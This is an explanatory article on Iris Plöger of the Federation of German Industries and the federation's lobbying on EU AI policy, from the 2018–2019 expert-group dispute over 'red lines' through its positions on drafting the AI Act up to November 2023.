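# Iris Plöger and German industry's position on AI regulation

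## Who Iris Plöger is and what the BDI wants from AI

Iris Plöger is a German lawyer who sat on the executive board of the Federation of German Industries (Bundesverband der Deutschen Industrie, BDI) from April 2017 until the end of 2025. The BDI is the umbrella body of the country's industry associations, and Plöger's responsibilities included digital policy, which covered artificial intelligence. She was also one of the 52 members of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed in June 2018 and which wrote non-binding ethics guidelines. The EU has since passed a binding law, the AI Act. The BDI lobbied on it throughout the drafting and has campaigned since 2024 to delay and narrow it. Most of the federation's papers on AI name staff experts as contacts, and Plöger has made few public remarks of her own about AI, so her statements need to be distinguished from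 the federation's.

### Plöger's career

The BDI's own profile, *Iris Plöger*, outlines her career. She was born in Hamburg in 1971, studied law in Kiel and Britain, and then worked as an academic assistant at Kiel University's Institute for Economic and Tax Law. After the second state examination, which qualifies German lawyers to practise, she joined the international law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer in 2000 and specialised in competition and IT law. She moved to the BDI's law department in 2004. In 2015 she became head of its department for digitalisation and industrial value chains, and from 2016 she ran a department covering digitalisation, innovation and healthcare.

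In 2016 the BDI announced that its vice presidents had agreed to nominate Plöger for promotion to the executive board from 1 April 2017. Joachim Lang, who then headed the energy company E.ON's Berlin office, was to take over as Director General on the same day. Falling Walls' *Iris Plöger*, a conference profile from 2025, lists digitalisation, innovation, healthcare, law, competition and consumer policy in her board portfolio. AI was one topic within one of those fields, which may partly explain why she spoke about it so rarely in public.

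Plöger left the BDI's board at the end of 2025, according to FGS Global's *Iris Plöger*, the profile on her new employer's website. FGS Global (2026), a communications and public affairs consultancy, announced her as a partner in its Berlin office from 1 April 2026, advising clients on economic policy and regulation with a focus on Europe. The BDI's (2026) organisation chart from April 2026 is consistent with this, listing Tanja Gönner as Director General, Holger Lösch as her deputy and Wolfgang Niedermark as the only other board member. Some outdated BDI pages still show Plöger in office. Anything the BDI has published on AI since January 2026 appeared after she left the board.

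### The BDI and how it reaches a position

The BDI's members are industry associations, not individual companies. It had 39 member associations according to its *Our mission Statement* (2023), and through them it claims to represent more than 100,000 companies with around eight million employees in Germany. The BDI now puts the workforce at "more than eight million" and industry's share of German economic output at just under a quarter. In its accounts for 2025, it reported income of €31.1 million, of which €29.7 million came from membership fees. In the lobby register of the German parliament, the Bundestag (2024), the BDI declared that it spent about €8.4 million on lobbying in 2022. The register lists Plöger among 88 employees who lobbied directly.

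The BDI develops its positions in committees. Its guide to them (BDI, 2021) counted more than 3,000 representatives from companies and associations, spread over 17 committees and more than a hundred working groups. Only the member associations may appoint these representatives, and each association, regardless of size, may send up to three to any committee. AI had its own working group, "artificial intelligence and autonomous systems", under the committee for the digital economy, telecommunications and media. That committee had two chairs in 2021: Gunther Kegel, who ran the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs and presided over the electrical industry's association ZVEI, and Wolfgang Hackenberg of the network supplier Nokia. The BDI's *Presidential Board* is above the committees and directs the content of all the federation's work.

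A BDI position on AI is therefore the result of bargaining among sectors, and a board member who presents it is speaking for the federation. The figure of 100,000 companies is the number that the BDI's member associations cover, and those companies have not necessarily approved the text.

Since Plöger's departure, the federation has rearranged the departments beneath the board. An earlier BDI chart shows "Digitalisation and Innovation" as a separate department under Thomas Koenen. He and Matthias Wachter now head a department for innovation, security and technology. The BDI justified the new structure by citing the pace of technological change and the need for cooperation across fields. Lösch, the deputy director general, now speaks to the press on the AI Act, while staff members handle the position papers. Polina Khubbeeva and Florian Pühl were the contacts for the February paper on the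 latest amendments (BDI, 2026). Peter Leibinger of the machine builder Trumpf has been president since the start of 2025. The BDI reports that its members have re-elected him for a second term from January 2027.

### How the EU makes a law, and what the AI Act covers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws such as the AI Act. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each decide on their own amendments. Negotiators from the three institutions then agree on a text in private meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and Council must both approve it. A law can enter into force long before all its provisions apply. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans have applied since February 2025. The original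 timetable set August 2026 for most of the remaining rules and August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU product law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing those later dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which had to go through the same process in Parliament and Council.

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It prohibits some practices, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation of people's behaviour. Firms may sell and use high-risk AI only if they meet requirements on risk management, documentation, human oversight and more. AI counts as high-risk if it is intended for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring. It also counts as high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on machines, lifts and medical devices, or a safety component of one, and the law requires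 an independent body to check the product. Some other systems carry only a duty of transparency, so that people know, for example, that they are dealing with a chatbot. Most AI faces no new obligations under these tiers. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk tier. In a paper on public administration, *KI-Systeme für eine effiziente, medienbruchfreie und Ende-zu-Ende digitalisierte Verwaltung nutzen* (2024), the BDI interprets this as exempting systems that only assist a human. The exemption is narrower than that, because the system must pose no significant risk, and a system that profiles people remains high-risk regardless.

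### Industrial AI

Most of the BDI's members come under the law through the Annex I route, which explains the term "industrial AI" in the federation's later papers. *Potenzial Industrieller KI entfesseln, Doppelregulierung abbauen*, a July 2025 position paper from the electrical industry's association, the ZVEI, defines it as AI applied in industrial settings. The ZVEI adds that such methods have been in use for decades and that existing product safety law already covers them in various areas. It says Germany lags in the commercial use of AI generally, most visibly in large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but not in industrial AI, where German firms can combine software with long experience of controlling physical machinery.

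Much of the AI used in industry is more ordinary than the debate about AI suggests. While the AI Act was still being drafted, a BDI web page listed automatic error detection in production, sorting customers' e-mails and answering their standard questions as examples of simple applications. Only the first is specific to factories. The other two are office software that a bank or a retailer might equally use, so an argument for lighter rules on machine controls does not automatically apply to everything an industrial company does with AI.

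Lösch, the BDI's deputy director general, drew on this distinction in a press statement during the negotiations over the amendments, saying that industrial AI was too often "regulated as if it were generic consumer applications". The criticism has some merit where a machine already has to pass a safety check. It is less persuasive as a description of the whole Act, since most consumer applications are not high-risk and the Annex I route exists because the products on that list can injure people.

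### The economic case: research that does not reach the factory

Plöger's clearest statement on AI policy concerned investment, not regulation. Schahinian (2018) reported it on 12 June 2018 in *The BDI calls for the promotion of AI startups*, published on the website of the Hannover Messe, the industrial trade fair. Plöger thought Germany risked losing ground to the United States and China. She considered the country strong in basic research, but said "far too little account is still taken" of the findings. She saw it as politicians' job to improve the transfer of technology to industry and to support AI start-ups.

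The rest of the article mixes Plöger's views with the BDI's. According to Hannover Messe, more money also had to go into research and development, preferably together with other EU states and the Commission, and "the Franco-German engine" was one of Europe's strengths. The article puts private AI investment in Europe at "only" €2.4 billion and calls the North American figure considerably higher, but doesn't give it. It attributes to the BDI itself the suggestion that public support schemes could attract more private money. It also cites the consultancy Roland Berger, which found that almost 40 percent of all AI start-ups were in the United States and recommended a Europe-wide legal status for start-ups, more investment in young companies and support for AI talent.

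The investment gap has not closed. The ZVEI puts private AI investment in 2023 at more than $67 billion in the United States and $11 billion in Europe, including $1.91 billion in Germany. Europe's total is several times the 2018 figure, but the two numbers may use different definitions, so a growth rate based on them could be misleading. The 2023 figures are safer to compare with each other, and they put US investment at about six times Europe's.

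By the mid-2020s the BDI had widened its case. In October 2025, with Plöger still on the board but Khubbeeva as the contact, the BDI (2025) called AI a decisive competitive factor that could ease the shortage of skilled workers and make better use of resources. Its 2024 paper on public administration, for which Steven Heckler of the digital department was the contact, applied the same reasoning to the state. The BDI cited 360,000 unfilled public-sector posts and expected the number of permit procedures to double by 2030, with up to 20,000 additional cases. It wanted authorities to decide standard applications within three months, software to decide alone wherever the law leaves no discretion, and officials to keep the final word on discretionary decisions. As evidence that this can work, it pointed to a federal culture fund where AI-assisted processing had saved up to 33,000 working hours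 a year. The BDI acknowledged its interest, describing industry as both a supplier of such systems and a "power user" of the administration that would run them.

### What the government funded

Plöger's statement appeared while the German government was preparing its first national AI strategy. The government published key points for the strategy five weeks later, on 18 July 2018 (Bundesregierung, 2018). These drew on an expert forum's recommendations from March 2017 and a hearing the Chancellor convened on 29 May 2018. Both came before Plöger's article, so the key points should not be read as a response to her. The complaint about weak transfer was already common by then.

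The cabinet adopted the strategy on 15 November 2018, with €3 billion for AI research and development, according to *Helmholtz begrüßt die neue Strategie der Bundesregierung zu Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2018), a press release from the Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft, Germany's largest research organisation. The strategy's aims matched much of what Plöger had asked for. When the research minister presented it to parliament in February 2019, the first of its four pillars was help for business, particularly small and medium-sized firms, through close cooperation between research, development and practice (Bundesregierung, 2019). On the eve of the cabinet's decision, the president of Bitkom, the digital industry's association, which does not speak for the BDI, objected that €3 billion by 2025 came to €500 million a year and fell far short (Bitkom, 2018).

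In 2020 the government raised the total to €5 billion. By May 2023, with two and a half years left, it had paid out only €1.28 billion, about a quarter of the money, according to the KI Bundesverband (2023), an association of AI companies. On these figures, slow spending was a bigger obstacle in the first half of the 2020s than the amount promised. Neither Plöger's call for more investment nor Bitkom's calculations had addressed this problem.

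The federal government's Hightech Agenda of July 2025 again named AI as a key technology. Two months later, the BDI and its French counterpart, MEDEF, returned to the Franco-German theme of 2018. In *Artificial Intelligence as a driver of transformation in the EU* (2025), they asked the EU to make AI the strategic core of its industrial policy and warned of "regulatory overclocking", a worry absent from the Hannover Messe article. In 2026 the economics ministry, the industry associations and the industrial trade unions issued joint positions on innovation policy. The BDI's summary of them begins with almost the same diagnosis Plöger made in 2018, that Germany has strong research but its good ideas too often fail to become successful businesses there.

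The Federal Statistical Office found that 20 percent of German companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2024, up from 12 percent a year earlier. In the electrical and digital industry, 40 percent of firms told the ZVEI that AI was of great importance to their business model. The biggest obstacles they named were unclear economic benefit, missing data or fear of its misuse, and a lack of skilled staff. Regulation is also a concern. Of these firms, 65 percent did not yet know how they would implement the AI Act, and in a 2025 survey by the DIHK, the umbrella body of the chambers of commerce, nearly a third of businesses called legal uncertainty a major hurdle to digitising their processes. But simpler rules will not lead a firm to adopt AI if it cannot see the economic benefit, and on the ZVEI's evidence, unclear benefit is a more common difficulty than regulation.

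## The EU expert group and the dispute over red lines, 2018 to 2019

Plöger took part in EU policy on AI as a member of the Commission's expert group, which had nine months to write ethics guidelines. The members disagreed over whether to name uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Two of them drafted a list of such uses, which they called red lines. The April 2019 guidelines contain no red lines, and critics inside the group blamed industry for their absence.

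### Selection and working methods

The Commission took applications to the expert group from 9 March to 9 April 2018, according to EU Monitor's register entry *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, later told the European Parliament that applicants needed proven competence in AI and good English, and that those applying in a personal capacity had to be free of conflicts of interest (*Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, 2022). The conflict-of-interest test did not apply to people who represented an organisation or a shared interest, so lobbyists could join openly in that role.

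The group's 52 members came from 28 countries, and 44 percent were women (Smuha 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). Nathalie Smuha is a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, so she knows the process from the inside and has some stake in how it looks. A blog has a copy of the original membership list (dinamic1hc 2018, *europa.eu AI*). Plöger was far from the only representative of German industry, since SAP, Bosch, BMW, Bayer and Zalando all had people in the group at the start.

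The group had to give the Commission ethics guidelines for organisations that build or use AI, and policy and investment recommendations for the EU institutions and national governments. A separate working group prepared each document. Nozha Boujemaa of the French research institute Inria chaired the working group on ethics, and Barry O'Sullivan, a computer scientist at University College Cork, chaired the one on policy and investment. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a Finnish businessman who sat on SAP's supervisory board, chaired the group as a whole.

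The rules of procedure called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed. A member who disagreed could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. Smuha reports that the members met in person nine times before adopting the guidelines, and that all of them signed. A note on the first page of the guidelines states that not all members agree with every statement, so a signature is weak evidence of a member's view of any particular passage.

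### The guidelines and the recommendations

In the guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. The ethical part rests on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, meaning roughly that people can find out how a system reached its decision. The members derived seven requirements from these principles, which the European Commission's official summary, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), lists as human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

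An assessment list turns the requirements into questions for developers. Hegemann (2019), in *Eine Frage der Ethik*, an article for the German news site ZEIT ONLINE, cites questions such as whether the company has checked how its system reacts in unfamiliar surroundings and whether it has taken steps to stop staff from relying on the system too much. Hegemann also writes that if a bank uses AI to decide on loans, human oversight could mean that a rejected applicant can insist on talking to an employee.

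The guidelines were not binding. The group's members had wanted to test the assessment list on real cases before publishing it, but according to Smuha the deadline made that impossible. They asked the Commission for a trial period instead, which ran from June to December 2019. The group presented a revised list in July 2020.

The 33 policy recommendations followed on 26 June 2019. They cover society, the private sector, the public sector and research, according to Wired-Gov's *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (2019). Access Now, a digital rights organisation that had an employee on the group, criticised the document in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* for aiming above all to get AI into use as widely and as soon as possible.

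But the group went further on prohibitions in June than it had in April. It called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals and advised against disproportionate mass surveillance. *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that three of the group's members had founded, includes both among its highlights. The group's warning about surveillance was oddly hedged. VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019) quotes the members as calling a pervasive system "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels".

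Other recommendations anticipated the structure of the later law. According to *An EU Approach to AI*, a commentary from the Irish think tank IIEA, the members proposed sorting AI into risk classes so that the rules would be proportionate to the danger, and advised against giving AI systems legal personality. Smuha writes that they also wanted the EU to consider compulsory traceability, audits and advance checks for systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

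### From red lines to critical concerns

*No red lines*, a news report by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with members, gives the fullest account of the dispute. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, told them that he and Urs Bergmann were originally responsible for defining what nobody in Europe should do with AI. Bergmann developed algorithms for the online fashion retailer Zalando, so one of the two people drafting the red lines came from industry. The pair held several workshops and drew up a list that included the scoring of citizens, as in China, the automated identification of people by face recognition, AI systems that conceal what they are, and research on autonomous weapons. Hegemann's description of the list also includes artificial consciousness (a system that might be able to feel) and systems that make moral decisions without human control.

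A leaked early version of the guidelines had a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", which listed uses that "should not happen on EU-territory", according to *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a blog post by Plöger's former law firm, Freshfields. The expert group (AI HLEG) published its official draft, *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, on 18 December 2018. It has a section on "critical concerns" instead, which opens with an admission that the members had not agreed how far the listed areas were a concern at all. The heading changed before the public consultation began, so the change was not a response to the more than 500 comments submitted.

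The entries came with qualifications. The members expressed "strong concerns" about automated identification where neither existing law nor the protection of core values clearly justified it, and they gave fraud detection as an example of a legitimate purpose. They backed the European Parliament's call for a common legal position on autonomous weapons, but added that such weapons could reduce collateral damage. Their main worry about scoring was public authorities that rate a person's moral character in general. For narrower kinds of scoring, such as in schools, they asked for transparency and ideally a way to opt out. One flat prohibition remained in the part of the draft on citizens' rights: "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." Artificial consciousness appeared in a subsection on longer-term concerns, which the members described as "highly controversial".

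The final text of April 2019 does not contain "red lines" or "non-negotiable". Near the end, it still lists covert AI, scoring, the tracking of individuals and autonomous weapons as examples of critical concerns. Only a footnote remains of the subsection on long-term risks. In it, some members count artificial consciousness among such risks, and "many others consider this unrealistic".

Metzinger's conclusion that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles is a little too strong. Smuha points to a passage under which certain rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and may not be traded off against other goals. Where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, work on a system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger acknowledged this himself in slides from March 2019 that are on the European Parliament's website. But the final text does not name any use of AI to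 which the passage applies. A company that wants to sell face recognition to the police must therefore judge for itself whether the passage applies, whereas a red line would have settled the question.

### Who objected

Metzinger said the group's many industry representatives had pushed to remove the term "red lines". Ursula Pachl, deputy director general of the European consumer organisation BEUC and also a member of the group, said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure it came out of the document. Bonefeld-Dahl headed DigitalEurope, a technology association whose members include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and she declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. Metzinger and Pachl had both lost the argument, so this is one side's account, but they may well be right, as the wording did change in the way industry reportedly wanted.

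The removal of the long-term risks had other causes. Klöver and Fanta report that the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if that section stayed. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician from outside the group, had worked with Metzinger on text for the guidelines, but none of it made the final version (Haggstrom 2019). Smuha writes that on the most controversial points, opinion often did not divide between industry, academia and civil society. Her examples are artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that could learn any intellectual task a human can, and a principle of "do good" that was in the December draft but not in the final text. She does not make the same claim about scoring or face recognition. Ethicists thus contributed directly to the removal of artificial consciousness, while Metzinger and Pachl give the only detailed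 explanation for the rest of the list.

### The charge of industry dominance

Metzinger published an opinion piece in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel as soon as the guidelines were out. In the excerpts reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", and a compromise he was not proud of, though he also thought they were the best in the world on the subject. He called what had gone wrong "ethics washing", which he defined in his slides as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation.

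Pachl criticized the group's membership as too dominated by industry. She pointed out that it had no academic expert on data protection, while SAP was in effect represented three times, by its own employee, DigitalEurope and the chairman.

Metzinger's best-known figure is that only four of the 52 members were ethicists. The membership list roughly supports this. Four members held posts mainly in philosophy or the ethics of technology (Metzinger, Floridi, Mark Coeckelbergh and Aimee van Wynsberghe), and three more, Raja Chatila, Karen Yeung and Gry Hasselbalch, had "ethics" in their job titles. But the other 48 included computer scientists, lawyers, a trade unionist and consumer advocates. The shortage of ethicists is a fair complaint about a group writing ethics guidelines, but it does not show that industry controlled the group.

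The number of industry members is a better test. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 from companies, or 26 with the lobbying associations, which is half the group. Some members later left, and the Commission replaced them from a reserve list. Breton gave the final total as 50, with 23 from industry, 17 from academia and 10 from civil society and public bodies. By these figures, industry was the largest bloc at 46 percent but had no majority. Breton did not say how he classified associations such as the BDI. If he counted any of them as civil society, industry's real share was higher.

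Smuha replies that no bloc could impose its views on the others, because the group worked by consensus. This is more convincing for additions to the text than for deletions. A red line needed nearly everyone's agreement, so a determined minority could keep it out. Dignum and Floridi were enough on their own to make a credible threat over the long-term risks. Industry, with at least 23 seats, could probably have blocked a list of prohibitions without a majority.

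There were decent reasons for including so many companies, though they do not explain why a list of forbidden uses had to be removed. Breton said that the group's work covered the development and use of AI as well as ethics, and that the Commission wanted firms of different sizes from different sectors. Smuha adds that companies would have to put the voluntary guidelines into practice. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), a statement issued the day the guidelines were published, Bonefeld-Dahl called the result a "breakthrough" because such a diverse group had achieved it. She argued that trying out the assessment list in real life would help avoid unforeseen consequences, and did not mention red lines. Bitkom (2019) also welcomed the guidelines, as a basis for every company that develops or uses AI in Europe.

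Smuha replied to the charge of ethics washing that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so critics who disliked that should have addressed the Commission. She added that the group had appointed a small legal task force to remove anything that could make ethics look like a substitute for law. Pachl complained more specifically that the group had suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines, which gave companies more time before any binding rules. That delay was short. The December draft had promised the policy recommendations for May 2019, and they appeared in late June. The Commission proposed a binding law less than two years later. If some companies hoped that a debate on ethics would prevent regulation altogether, they were disappointed, though the outcome doesn't prove what they intended.

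Metzinger was still dissatisfied a year later. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, he and Coeckelbergh complained that the Commission had published its White Paper on AI, a forerunner of the law, in February 2020 without waiting for the group's final results. They welcomed the Commission's plan to check high-risk AI before sale, but called the group's few ethicists "nothing but a fig leaf". They also said the Commission had mostly ignored the group's detailed proposals. If so, that limits how much industry could have gained by dominating the group.

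### Plöger's part

Very little is on record about what Plöger did in the group. The December draft lists her among its 52 members, with the BDI as her affiliation. Smuha reports that every member signed the final guidelines, so Plöger presumably did too. Neither Metzinger nor Pachl names her in their published criticisms, and Smuha, Hegemann, and Klöver and Fanta do not mention her in their accounts of the dispute. She made no known statement on the guidelines, and there is no indication of which working group she joined.

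Plöger's seat in the group does not show which side she took, if any, since Bergmann also came from a company and helped write the red lines. The statements by DigitalEurope and Bitkom do not establish the views of Plöger or the BDI. The group's extended mandate ended in July 2020 with a paper that applied its recommendations to three areas, including manufacturing, which was close to the BDI's interests. It is also unclear what Plöger contributed to that paper, if anything.

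### Which red lines became law

Two of the red lines reappear in altered form in Article 5 of the AI Act, which contains the law's outright prohibitions. The European Commission says the group's seven requirements guided its legislative plans, but this does not show that Article 5 came from Metzinger and Bergmann's list. The group's call in June 2019 for a ban on scoring is the more obvious precedent for that prohibition.

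The ban on social scoring covers companies as well as public authorities, so in that respect it is wider than a red line against scoring by the state. It applies only where the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in a context unrelated to the original data. Article 5 also forbids the police to use live face recognition and similar biometric systems in public spaces, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent terrorist attacks or other imminent threats to life, or locate suspects in serious cases. Searching recorded footage afterwards is classed as high-risk but is not prohibited. Article 5 does ban the indiscriminate collection of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases.

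The Act deals with covert AI mainly through the transparency duty in Article 50. Article 5 covers deception only if it materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because it exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh had already criticised the White Paper for leaving out autonomous weapons. The Act does not prohibit artificial consciousness.

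## The BDI and the drafting of the AI Act, 2021 to 2023

The Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021. In *EU rules for artificial intelligence*, a web page from that year, the BDI welcomed the plan to tie duties to risk but called the definition of high-risk AI too broad, because less risky industrial applications would also have to meet the full requirements. It predicted that this would deter smaller companies, especially start-ups, from developing industrial AI. The BDI also liked the planned regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out AI under a regulator's supervision, but thought they did not go far enough.

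The BDI's main papers on the draft, from July and September 2023, set out the federation's positions and do not quote Plöger. The September paper lists Polina Khubbeeva as its editor.

The BDI followed its first response with detailed comments in November 2021. In the notice announcing them, *Proposal for a Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), it saw "considerable need for improvement in many areas". It was friendlier towards the draft report by Parliament's two lead committees, welcoming numerous amendments in its *Comments on the IMCO-LIBE Draft Report on the European AI Act* while still asking for significant changes. The machine builders' association, the VDMA, objected more narrowly that AI in the safety components of machines would count as high-risk even where machinery law already applied, which meant extra work for its members.

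### The product route and the example of a lift

The VDMA's complaint concerned Article 6(1), which sets out when product-related AI counts as high-risk. The draft, which Bitkom (2022) reproduced with its own proposed edits, sets two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a listed product or a listed product itself, and the law covering that product must require a third-party assessment before sale.

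In *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), its September paper for the trilogues, the BDI asked for a further condition, under which AI would be high-risk only if it had "a direct influence on the safety-relevant elements" that cause the product to need outside assessment. Being part of a product that needs assessment for some other reason would not be enough.

In one hypothetical lift, an AI system uses a camera to decide whether the doorway is clear and the doors may close. In another, an AI system analyses motor vibrations to forecast when parts will need replacing. EU law requires an independent body to take part in assessing every new lift, so both lifts meet that part of the test whatever their software does. The classification then depends on whether the AI is a safety component.

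The door control would be high-risk with or without the BDI's condition. If it fails, the doors can injure someone, and it acts directly on a part of the lift that the safety assessment has to cover.

The maintenance forecast is harder to classify. The Act's definition of a safety component covers parts that perform a safety function and parts whose failure endangers people or property. If technicians inspect the lift on a fixed schedule anyway, a bad forecast mainly costs the owner money, so the system would probably not be high-risk even under the Commission's wording. But if the owner skips inspections because the software has reported that the brake is in good condition, a missed fault could hurt passengers, and the software might count as a safety component. The BDI's condition would probably exempt it, since the software does not control the brake.

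The extra condition would thus have mattered most for AI that affects safety indirectly. The BDI had a good case for a clearer boundary, because a manufacturer needs to know which rules apply before it designs a product. Its case for exempting every indirect influence was weaker, since a decision based on a bad forecast can hurt people.

The final Act does not contain the condition, and the boundary is still disputed. In June 2025, ZVEI's *Verschlankung des AI Acts* named Article 6(1), read together with the list of product laws, as a particularly serious source of uncertainty for the electrical and digital industry. One difficulty is that machinery law counts a component as a "safety component" only if it has a safety function and its failure would endanger people, whereas the AI Act requires only one of the two.

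### What counts as AI

The AI Act's risk categories apply only to software that meets its legal definition of AI. The Commission's first draft covered software built with any of a long list of techniques, including ordinary statistical methods, so industry had reason to worry that it would cover conventional programs.

The BDI responded in July 2023 with a proposed definition of AI that was much too narrow. *Kernforderungen zur EU-Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023), published jointly with the BDA, the umbrella body of German employers' associations, called for the definition to include only systems that continue to learn by themselves. This would exclude systems established in industry for years, such as those in robotics.

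Taken literally, this would have excluded most of the AI that people were arguing about. A language model normally learns during training, after which its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, stay fixed. Conversations with users don't change them. The developer may later train a new version, but the model doesn't keep learning by itself. Software that ranks job applicants or recognises faces can also have fixed parameters and still discriminate against people.

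The wording reflects a real concern. A system that continues to learn can behave differently after an inspector has approved it, so it may need additional checks. That justifies extra duties for such systems, but not an exemption for the rest. The BDI and BDA probably did not intend their definition to exclude so much, because the same paper has a section on how the Act should treat foundation models, most of which would not have counted as AI under that definition.

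By September the BDI had changed its wording and was asking for a "machine-based system with learning capability" that is designed to operate with elements of autonomy. A model that learned during training and then stopped can plausibly meet this description. The BDI also praised Parliament and the Council for moving towards the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, since companies that sell internationally benefit from a common definition. It still thought Parliament's text would cover almost any program that produces an output. The limits were in a recital, an explanatory passage that is not binding in the way an article is, and the BDI wanted them in the definition itself.

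### Choosing between three texts

The September paper is more pragmatic than the BDI's general warnings about overregulation. The federation assumed that only ideas already raised by the Commission, Parliament or the Council could still get into the law, so it went through the disputed articles and named the version it preferred. It chose Parliament's text, alone or together with another institution's, on eight of 15 points. These included human oversight, where Parliament's text took the degree of automation into account. The BDI argued that some industrial processes are too fast for a person to supervise directly, and that human intervention can even be dangerous. It also supported a narrow permission, backed by the Commission and Council, to process sensitive personal data to detect bias.

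The BDI rejected every version on two points. One was the fundamental rights impact assessment, Parliament's proposal that organisations using high-risk AI should first examine how it might affect people's rights. The BDI called this an unjustified barrier to market entry and said it had no value because Parliament's version of Article 9 already required the AI's provider to consider fundamental rights in its risk management. This argument was inconsistent, because the same paper criticised the Article 9 requirement as too broad and undefined to apply. The two duties also fall on different organisations. The developer of a credit-scoring system may know its error rate, but the bank knows which customers it will use the system on and what happens to those it rejects.

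The July paper was more ambitious about outside checks. The BDI and BDA wanted companies to certify high-risk AI themselves, with compulsory third-party assessment only for especially risky applications in particular sectors. They said outside assessments cost money, delay innovation and hardly reduce risk, but gave no evidence for the last claim. Their worry that the assessment bodies would lack trained staff was reasonable. The final Act lets providers assess most Annex III systems themselves, as the Commission had originally proposed, and leaves products to the procedures in their own safety laws.

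### Who is responsible for a foundation model

The other point on which the BDI rejected every version was Article 28b, Parliament's list of duties for the makers of foundation models. The Commission wrote its draft before ChatGPT made such models famous, and dealt with them only indirectly. The Council's position of December 2022 extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose AI, but according to Bitkom (2023), a provider could avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. In June 2023, Parliament instead adopted obligations for foundation models themselves.

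The BDI objected that this broke with the logic of the Act, which regulates AI according to its intended purpose. A foundation model has no single purpose, and its maker may not know what other companies will build with it, so the BDI concluded that the maker often cannot identify the risks of a specific use and therefore cannot reduce them. It argued that responsibility should lie with whoever decides what the finished system is for.

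Recruitment software shows why this is partly right. A company that adapts a language model to sort job applications knows which jobs it is filling, what data it feeds in and whether a person reviews the rejections. The model's maker knows none of this, so holding the maker solely responsible for how the company treats applicants would be strange.

To help companies that adapt AI models, the BDI accepted limited duties on model makers to share information, for instance so that others could explain a system's results. It warned against a "monopolization" of the relevant knowledge. It opposed requiring model makers to assess a model's effects on democracy and the rule of law, which it considered a job for governments.

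But a developer that doesn't know every use of its model may still be able to foresee some dangers. The July paper asked that developers be allowed to rule out applications with specific risks, which they can sensibly do only if they can anticipate some of those risks. The September paper first proposed limiting the duty to assess risks to those already known and identifiable, but then asked for the main provision to be deleted.

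The BDI's position on copyright hardened over the same two months. Parliament wanted makers of generative AI to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. In July the BDI and BDA asked for a discussion of whether this was feasible and what "sufficiently detailed" meant. In September the BDI wanted the requirement removed, calling it technically unfeasible and very burdensome. It pointed out that EU copyright law already lets rights holders opt out of having their works mined for data. But a rights holder who has opted out still needs a way to find out whether a developer respected that choice.

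### The confrontation of November 2023

Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, sought a compromise through a tiered system, with stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported shortly before a technical meeting on 14 November that France and Germany were among the governments opposed to it. The talks had broken down at a Council working group on 9 November, where some governments resisted any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023).

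The BDI and its French counterpart, MEDEF, then wrote jointly to the negotiators to oppose the two-tier regulation of foundation models and general-purpose AI, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 17 November. A day later, Germany, France and Italy circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted by Table.Media. Under the proposal, model makers would publish technical information about their models, including the results of bias studies, and would face sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code. The three governments argued, much as the BDI had in September, that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself" (translation from Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*).

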